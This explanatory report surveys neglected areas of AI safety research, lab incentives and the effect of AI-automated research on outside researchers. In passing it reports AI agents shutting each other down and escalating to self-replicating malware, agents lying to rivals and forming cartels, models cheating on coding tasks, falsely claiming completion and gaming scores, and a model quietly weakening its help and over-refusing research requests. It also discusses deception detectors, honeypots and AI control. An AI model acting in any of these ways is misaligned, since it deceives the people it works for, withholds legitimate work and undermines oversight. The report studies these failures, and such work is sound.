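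In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million, with the Cooperative AI Foundation, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Google.org and the British state funder ARIA as partners. Google DeepMind wrote that no single lab could solve the problem alone. Under the terms in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, grants run for one or two years and go up to $1 million. Companies can't lead a project, and independent researchers need a charity to manage the award. Reviewers also ask whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves, so the labs' half of the argument is now more or less a condition of funding.

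At an assumed $200,000 per researcher per year, $10 million would fund 25 people for two years, about as many people as Arb Research counted in the whole field. The funders planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026. If the call attracts enough good proposals, the main obstacle was a lack of money, because universities and charities could already have done the work.

Testing different companies' newest models together is harder to arrange, because a university can't get unreleased models from two rivals through a grant. But UK AISI has run the same hacking test on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a government institute might be able to host such tests if both companies agreed.

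### Systems that are safe by design

Developers mostly judge a model safe when they look for dangerous behaviour and find none. They can test only a small share of the situations the model will encounter, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than usual. Some researchers would rather build systems whose safety they can establish in advance.

The most ambitious version is called Guaranteed Safe AI. Researchers would precisely define the outcomes they want to avoid, prove mathematically that a certain kind of system keeps the risk of those outcomes below a set limit, and train a capable system of that kind. Each step is difficult. For example, a proof based on the wrong definition of harm would protect nobody, and researchers don't understand today's neural networks well enough to prove much about what they will do.

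Delaney and colleagues also put agent foundations in this category, along with whole brain emulation, which would copy the structure of the human brain in the hope of producing humanlike values. (Emulation might create a conscious being, which is a good reason for caution.) They expected companies to have little interest in any of these approaches, because none would improve current products, and a provably safe system might at first be less capable than its competitors.

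Safety by design meets the first test only if we count companies alone. Among other organizations, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and LawZero both have tens of millions to spend. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on formal verification (proving that a system meets a specification) and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The programme was still accepting funding applications in September 2026.

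The doubts are mostly about tractability. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research*, adapted from a note for French officials, describes these approaches as still in development and their eventual value as speculative. Some reviewers of Delaney and colleagues' work also thought the topic particularly ambitious. Since ideas, money and willing teams are available, slow progress would probably mean the problem is hard.

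The lack of a suitable type of organization could still matter later. If the theory worked, someone would have to build a system that could compete with ordinary models. That might take a frontier lab's resources and a willingness to abandon the method behind the lab's existing products, and no current organization obviously has both.

### Harms that appear only in usage data

Research on what happens after AI models are released is the best candidate for a problem that no existing type of organization suits, because the companies that hold the logs could be hurt by the findings. Universities have less to lose, but according to Strauss and colleagues, university partnerships with companies usually limit access tightly and require company approval before publication.

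The need for approval matters because the findings could be used against the company in court. Families have sued Character.AI, which offers AI companions, over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A researcher who found a similar pattern in another company's logs might produce evidence for lawsuits against that company. Its lawyers would have good reason to refuse access even if its safety staff wanted the study.

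Even the companies may not see all the ways their models are used. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing individual users, covered conversations in the Claude app but not in products that other businesses built on Claude. Those businesses have to provide many of their own safeguards. When Strauss and colleagues wrote in 2025, there was little or no published research on how many did so, or how well.

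This problem passes the first test, with a qualification. Only a few percent of the generative AI papers in Strauss and colleagues' sample dealt with high-stakes uses, but companies also monitor their products without publishing the results. Outsiders don't know how much of this monitoring counts as research, so it is safer to say that little research on the problem is published than that nobody is working on it.

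Giving researchers access to records of what AI systems do is tractable. Companies already keep these records, and commercial monitoring software increasingly stores them in standard formats. Strauss and colleagues think companies could use such formats to give approved researchers a controlled connection to the data.

There is some evidence that money is available too. In July 2025, Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who was writing in a personal capacity, said he wanted someone to found an organization to look for signs of misalignment in AI agents already in use. He suggested four activities:

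- analysing anonymized logs in partnership with AI companies
- setting up honeypots, which are fake environments that tempt an agent to take access or resources it shouldn't have
- interviewing companies that use agents heavily
- publishing case studies of agents that deceived or manipulated people

Only the log analysis needs an AI company's permission, so an ordinary charity could start on the others. But without the logs, it would have trouble estimating how often agents misbehave. Ten confirmed cases could come from a thousand conversations or a billion, and the policy response should be very different between the two.

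Companies take on legal risk when they open their data to researchers, and new money or another charity wouldn't remove it. Strauss and colleagues therefore recommend safe harbours, rules that protect these companies from some liability. They also compare AI with medicines, cars and aircraft, for which governments require independent testing and disclosure. Privacy is also a problem, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't want a stranger to read.

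### Shared software and long-run replication

Researchers need people to maintain the software they depend on and to repeat important experiments, ideally on each new generation of models. This work earns professors little credit and companies little money. The evidence that either kind of work is neglected is thin, although these incentives make it easy to argue that replication is.

None of Delaney and colleagues' 11 topics is software or replication. Arb Research's review concentrated on papers and blog posts and left out code repositories. Arb acknowledges that the review mostly captures work that already fits into a paper, so someone who spent 2025 fixing bugs in other people's research tools would barely appear in it.

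Some of this work does get done. Arb Research's list for 2025 includes Anthropic's release of its tools for tracing a model's internal steps, and Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. Companies have a reason to share such tools, because their own researchers need them and outside users find bugs. But a company can stop maintaining a free tool whenever its own staff move on. Funders also pay for shared equipment. The 2026 call for work on interacting agents lists realistic, reproducible test environments as one of its four priorities.

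Replication is less neglected than one would expect from academic incentives. Google DeepMind published negative results on sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, and said it was giving them lower priority. Anthropic and OpenAI ran their alignment tests on each other's models. Three people independently repeated Anthropic's J-lens study on an open-weight model with modest computing power.

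Repeating the same measurement for years is harder to fund. The 2026 call offers at most two years of funding, and Schmidt Sciences usually pays for longer projects in one-year gifts that depend on progress. A team that reports the same result three years in a row has learned something useful but may struggle to describe it as progress. METR's time-horizon series shows that a charity can do repeated measurement if its donors value the work. Maintaining software is an ordinary salaried job, so a donor who thinks it is neglected could pay one engineer for ten years without needing a new kind of institution.

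Hazell similarly proposed that experts summarize the field in "living literature reviews", articles on a single topic that the author keeps up to date. One commenter liked the idea and also wanted better journals, including an equivalent of *Nature* for AI safety. A journal would give authors academic credit but would do less for those whose contribution is correcting their old articles.

### Slow theory

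Few researchers work on alignment theory, even by generous estimates. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer techniques that bring benefits quickly, and thought that work on eliciting latent knowledge was often too theoretical to attract most of them. Universities can wait longer for results, but the people who decide on hiring and promotions still want publications.

Expectations about AI progress also affect theoretical work at any kind of organization, as MIRI's departure from agent foundations showed. Michael Dickens reviewed parts of the field for the think tank Rethink Priorities. According to the think tank's summary of his review, much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, while forecasts put the chance of such AI within 5 to 10 years at 25 to 75 percent.

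On those figures, a programme that needs 15 years has at least a 25 percent chance of finishing too late, and perhaps more than 75 percent. That gives funders a reason to spend less on slow theory, but not to spend almost nothing. A programme is still worth funding if it would be valuable enough in the cases where it finishes in time.

The evidence from the third test is mixed. Oxford's restrictions on hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute are one of the clearest cases of an unsuitable organization stopping well-funded people from working. But The Alignment Project had far more applicants than it could fund, so researchers were available, and many already had university posts.

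### How well did incentives predict the labs' research?

The argument that some alignment problems are neglected because no organization suits them depends on knowing which problems AI companies won't work on. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues tried to predict this by asking, for each research topic, whether work on it would improve a company's reputation, affect how governments regulated the company, or make its products more useful. They expected incentives to remain weak in three areas: models that researchers deliberately misalign for study, interactions among AI systems, and safety by design.

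They called these predictions tentative and gave no numbers. Nobody appears to have repeated their count with the same method, so readers can check what the companies have published since, but not whether each topic's share has grown.

| Topic | What the three companies have published since | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberately misaligned models | Studies by Anthropic and OpenAI, and related work by Google DeepMind | Mostly wrong |
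| Interactions among AI systems | Research by Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but few tests before release | Partly right |
| Safety by design | No formal safety proofs or alternatives to deep learning named in Arb Research's company entries for 2025 | Right so far |

Research on deliberately misaligned models looked unattractive on all three counts. It could alarm the public and give governments a reason to regulate. If it showed that a company knew of a danger, it could also help someone prove negligence after an accident. The models were simpler than the latest products, so the results seemed unlikely to improve them. Delaney and colleagues added that Anthropic might continue this work anyway, because its researchers had pioneered the approach.

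Anthropic did continue this work, testing lie detectors on a collection of dishonest models in 2025 and examining a model trained to cheat at coding in 2026. But OpenAI also published on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers study this by giving a model the bad examples on purpose. Google DeepMind published a related paper on how hard it is to test a deception detector without examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive.

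The most likely reason for the miss is that misalignment became a practical problem. By mid-2025, Hazell could cite models that gamed their evaluations and aimed for high scores instead of doing the task. A coding agent that fakes its results is a bad product, so a company has a commercial reason to learn how this behavior develops. Delaney and colleagues had also deliberately left out the values of a company's leaders and employees. Those values probably mattered at Anthropic, which has a team for stress-testing its alignment methods.

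Delaney and colleagues made a more cautious forecast about interacting systems. They expected the subject to become more relevant as companies sold more agents, and noted that DeepMind already had a team studying game theory and multi-agent systems. Since then, Google DeepMind has published a framework for the safety of networks of agents and a study of traps that agents might meet online, and has helped pay for outside research.

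Anderson describes experiments Anthropic ran on groups of Claude agents. In one, agents sharing a codebase had instructions to convert it to different programming languages. They tried to shut one another down, and the conflict escalated to self-replicating malware. In another, a coordinated group found about as many security flaws as agents working separately, after the researchers adjusted for how much text the agents had processed.

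Companies have been slower to put such tests into their release process. Anderson found only two examples in the reports that accompany new models. One was a set of basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and the other was Vending Bench Arena, in which AI agents run competing businesses. Claude models lied to rivals and formed illegal cartels there. Anthropic traced this behaviour to particular parts of the models' training, and it disappeared when the company left those parts out for Opus 4.8.

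Unclear responsibility may explain the pattern. Anthropic was clearly responsible for the agents in its experiments, which were all its own, and so was OpenAI for its agents that attacked Hugging Face. Responsibility is much less clear when agents from several companies trade or negotiate, which is the case the 2026 call is meant to cover. Google DeepMind's framework is an exception because it deals with wider networks, but writing a framework takes less cooperation than running a joint test. If this explanation is right, the incentives that Delaney and colleagues identified still apply to part of the subject.

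Safety by design turned out as expected. It still offers companies little they can sell soon, and deep learning has kept improving, so the incentives described in 2024 haven't changed much.

Delaney and colleagues also predicted that companies would take up AI control if outsiders showed that it was promising, and this later happened. Together, these results suggest that incentives are a reasonable guide for a year or two, as long as the technology doesn't change what is useful to a company. A funder who supports a topic because labs won't work on it should check that this is still true before renewing the grant.

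### Other explanations for neglect

A topic can have few researchers for reasons unrelated to organizational form. Each explanation makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody has a good idea | Funders offer money and get few convincing proposals |
| Funders prefer other topics | Researchers apply as soon as a funder's priorities change |
| The work has low prestige | People take it up if it brings better pay or more credit |
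| There are too few qualified people | Growth in the topic takes researchers from neighbouring ones |
| No form of organization suits it | Capable people with money still fail until they change the kind of organization they work in |

A lack of ideas could plausibly explain why safety by design and some theory are neglected. Funders' tastes are harder to blame for the neglect of technical work generally. Dickens decided not to look for neglected technical projects partly because many grantmakers were already doing so, and he named UK AISI, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Frontier Model Forum's fund. These grantmakers may still choose badly, since several funders with similar advisers could all miss the same topic. Dickens also admits that he made no serious attempt to measure how much money goes where.

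The simplest explanation for the state of shared software is that maintaining it brings little prestige. A researcher who publishes a new method gets invited to give talks, while the person who keeps the method's code working usually doesn't. Dickens's review raises the same problem with staging demonstrations for officials and coordinating public campaigns, which may seem less prestigious than research even where they do more good.

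Security has the clearest shortage of people. Hazell had heard that organizations outside the labs struggled to hire security specialists because they paid much less. More money would help, although some of the people it attracted would leave other useful jobs.

Hazell's full list is one grantmaker's view of what was missing, and seven of its ten projects involve starting a new organization or company. All seven could be ordinary charities or businesses, so they are evidence of missing organizations more than of missing types of organization. He also warned that most of the areas weren't "totally neglected", since some people were already working on similar projects.

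### Creating what is missing

Where no existing type of organization suits a problem, people can create a new one or divide the work differently. Dividing the work closed the gap in AI control. The work involved planning for a company's own model working against it, and Delaney and colleagues suspected that companies might avoid this because of the publicity. It also involved running the safeguards on real systems, which a small charity couldn't do. Redwood Research developed the approach first and the labs took it up later, so no organization needed both the freedom to plan for this threat and access to real systems at the start.

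The 2026 funding call on interacting agents brings together several kinds of organization. A company contributes knowledge of current agents, one charity manages the grants, another contributes knowledge of the research field, and a state agency provides public money. The arrangement is new, and the Cooperative AI Foundation appointed its first chief executive only in September 2026. The call bars companies from leading projects, which should help keep the work from becoming product development, although Google DeepMind both funds the call and develops systems under study.

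Neither solution works well for usage data, because outsiders can't collect a company's logs first and hand over the research later. A legislature could instead create a trustee that holds records from several companies. Approved researchers would send it questions and get back totals without seeing anyone's conversations, and no company could veto publication. Statistical agencies already let researchers study confidential records under similar restrictions.

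## Does automated research change who should do which work?

Safety researchers increasingly use AI models to write code, run experiments and read papers. A lab can use its newest model months before anyone else. For this reason, the mid-2026 essay on outsiders left building auditing tools to lab employees. By the same reasoning, labs would outproduce everyone at any research that an AI can both do and check, so outsiders would do better to choose work that is hard to verify.

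Automated research helps more when the AI can score its own attempts, because it can then make hundreds of them without waiting for a person. A jailbreak benchmark provides such a score. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a definition of honesty captures what people mean by the word, so a faster model mostly produces more drafts for people to read. An outside team with a slower AI assistant is therefore at less of a disadvantage when it works on the definition than when it works on jailbreaks.

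### Five ways to fall behind

*Model access for third-parties*, by Cleo Nardo, uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between what lab employees can use and what outside safety researchers can use. The post lists five possible causes, starting with the one Nardo expects to be most severe.

A lab may never release its best model, or may release it only to chosen partners. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations in April 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. It added about 150 more in June, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026). Nardo thinks there is perhaps a 10 percent chance that this is the last generation of models anyone can buy. But Nardo thinks it more likely than not that labs won't widely sell AI systems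 better than human researchers until they have built superintelligence.

The second cause is delay. The public got Fable 5, a Mythos-level model with extra safeguards, about two months after Mythos Preview (South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) covers the launch). The EU's cybersecurity agency waited longer. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in late May, and it got access in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency couldn't use. UK AISI didn't get that version before its release either, which ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Both agencies wanted to test the model, not to use it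 as an assistant, but a small charity is unlikely to get access faster than the EU did.

Safeguards can also make a released model less useful. Fable 5 launched with limits on requests about "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that without the limits it might speed up developers with weaker precautions. At first the model gave less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible, but Willison (2026) points out that the refusals remained. Hidden limits are worse than refusals for researchers, who can't tell whether an experiment failed because of a bad idea or a deliberately weakened assistant.

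Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). That figure doesn't measure the effect on safety researchers, who are a tiny share of users. If they and other AI researchers sent 0.1 percent of all requests (an invented figure), the limits could affect nearly a third of their requests. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the border between frontier development and much alignment research is extremely blurry. One commenter on Nardo's post said that Fable blocked anything involving pretraining, even for toy models, while another had done a lot of interpretability work on small models without a refusal.

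Removing safeguards could make the delay longer. Anthropic says that releasing Fable 5 with a precise biology filter, instead of the very broad one it used, would have taken weeks or months longer. Exemptions for researchers a lab has vetted would avoid this trade-off.

The fourth cause is price, along with limits on how much each customer can use. Nardo expects prices to rise but thinks philanthropists could pay them. Prices are low now. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that an AI researcher costs roughly $4 an hour in model use. At that rate, five of them working for two days would cost less than $1,000, plus the chips for their experiments. Donors can do little about usage limits, however.

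Nardo worries least about fine-tuning, which means training a model further for a particular task. A lab's own model should already be good at most research. If labs tune their models mainly for coding, outsiders who do conceptual work will have weaker assistants, and Nardo suggests that they write training tasks for the labs to use. (Researchers also want fine-tuning in order to study models, which is a separate need.)

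### What a three-month delay could cost

To show how the gap might grow, Nardo uses figures from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. Each figure is the speed of software research with AI as a multiple of its speed without AI. Nardo marks the two figures for older models in June 2028 as uncertain. The last column is the first speed divided by the second.

| Date in the projection | Newest models | Models 3 months old | Models 6 months old | Gap from a 3-month delay |
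| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 |

In February 2029, a lab with the newest models would do a year's worth of software research in a little over four days. An outside team with models three months old would need about six weeks, and one with models six months old would need more than three and a half months. The delay is the same length in every row, but it sets outside teams back further each time because progress keeps accelerating.

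These figures are projections that depend on AI research speeding up enormously within three years. Nardo also expects them to overstate the gap for outsiders, who will tend to work on subjects that AI speeds up less than it speeds up software.

Suppose, for example, that a fifth of the time on a project goes to thinking and discussion that AI can't speed up. With the February 2029 models, the lab would finish the project 4.8 times as fast as people working without AI, because 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/84) is about 4.8. The outside team would finish it 3.5 times as fast, so the ninefold gap between them would shrink to a factor of 1.4. If AI couldn't help with half of the project, the lab would be only about 10 percent faster than the outside team.

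Nardo writes that equal access might be worth more than ten times as many people in outside organizations. On the February 2029 figures, this estimate is roughly right for work that AI can do from start to finish. It is far too high for the project in the example, where ten times as many people could help much more than a slightly better assistant.

### When a benchmark can judge the work

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could improve the behaviour of other models. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open-weight model for about half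 an hour on a single chip. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

The agents had a precise target. For each benchmark,

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model's score rises from 60 to 70 percent, the method has closed a quarter of the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if the model doesn't improve on every benchmark, so an agent couldn't succeed by raising the score on only one. A method also failed if it clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

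The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models. The improvements were partial. On sycophancy, the complete system closed 23 percent of the gap in one comparison and 29 percent in another.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison strongly favored the AI. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw how it performed, while the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability. People who could run experiments for a week might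 do much better, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

A second result is less encouraging for people who hope to guide the AI. Chen and colleagues found that agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 that started from a human idea.

Almost none of this work required a lab. Anyone could buy access to Opus 4.8, the models it trained were open, and the code is public. One early experiment did need Anthropic, whose advantage was access to an unfinished model rather than a better assistant. In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's score on an automated alignment audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that same audit,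 so 65 percent may overstate the improvement.

### When people have to judge it

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model a task without a score. They took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The questions were how to describe and control the personas of language models, and how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question, and the original researchers then reviewed its paper.

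The agents did the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors.

The papers were still bad. The reviewers scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but dropped them after small and unconvincing tests. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept finding serious flaws in the drafts, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

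Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same problems, so the problems probably weren't specific to Claude. Two questions are a very small sample, though. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team also couldn't test Fable 5, because Anthropic limits that model's help with AI research.

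Opus 4.8 did well in one study and badly in the other, which fits the idea that AI is much better at research it can score. But the studies also used very different human standards. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' work with ideas people wrote in a day, while Kirgis and colleagues compared it with papers that had taken months.

### Will AI take over the conceptual work too?

An outsider who moves to hard-to-verify work takes the risk that AI will soon get good at it. The agents in the Kirgis study did better with more reasoning, and stronger models have come out since. When Chen and colleagues made agents discard unoriginal methods, an AI judge rated the winning methods as more novel than the human ideas for the same two failures. However, novelty improved the results on one failure and worsened them on the other.

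*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at UK AISI, 2026) gives a reason why AI could start producing conceptual work well before anyone should rely on it. The paper is about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge wrongly, such as deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much more capable one. Training an AI on human approval teaches it to satisfy reviewers, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

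Current models sometimes mislead people when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29 percent of samples. People can catch both fairly easily by running the code. A subtle mistake in an argument about what "honesty" means would be much harder to find.

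If Bowkis and colleagues are right, outsiders with good judgement will still have plenty to do, but more of their work will be reviewing. A theorist might spend less time writing new proposals and more time looking for false assumptions in proposals written by a lab's AI systems.

### Could outsiders get the same models?

Equal access would remove much of the reason for dividing the work this way. The two studies show that researchers inside and outside Anthropic could use Opus 4.8 in the summer of 2026. If a lab refuses an outsider access, they can also use open-weight models, which Epoch AI estimates are about four months behind the best released closed models. Researchers don't need a company's permission to use these models, and nobody can quietly weaken a copy they have already downloaded. In February 2029, though, a four-month lag would be worse than the ninefold gap in the table, and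 the lag behind labs' unreleased models would be longer.

Taking a job at a lab might not secure access to the best models either. A commenter on Nardo's post thinks the leading company may restrict its best model to a shrinking group of its own employees, and would rather push for wider access now than argue about it after that happens.

Equal access seems achievable for ordinary released models, but what happened with Mythos 5.1 makes it seem doubtful for the strongest ones. Outsiders planning a project that AI could do on its own should consider whether it would still be worth doing with a model several months old.

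### Who checks the lab's automated research?

Outside checks become more valuable as labs automate more of their own research. In Chen and colleagues' study, Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, reviewed the code before each run, and afterwards confirmed which suspicious runs had involved cheating. It found 39 cases among 1,601 runs. In most of them, agents had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. If there is a kind of cheating that Opus 4.8 fails to recognize, it could have missed it at every stage.

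Papers by copies of one AI are more likely to share a false assumption than papers by unrelated teams. Bowkis and colleagues call this correlated error. Ten papers might each conclude that a new model is safe, each with a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong could be 10 percent.

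Checking can be easy when the work has a score. A university that received one of Chen and colleagues' methods could use it to train a small model in half an hour, then test the model on a benchmark the university chose. It wouldn't need the strongest assistant, because it would be testing one method rather than searching through 150. It could also use another company's model to look for cheating.

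Outsiders have no such shortcut for work that is hard to judge, but they can measure how many mistakes get past reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. A university or government institute could run it with models already on sale. A lab could also run it, but would have to publish how many errors its own reviewers had missed.
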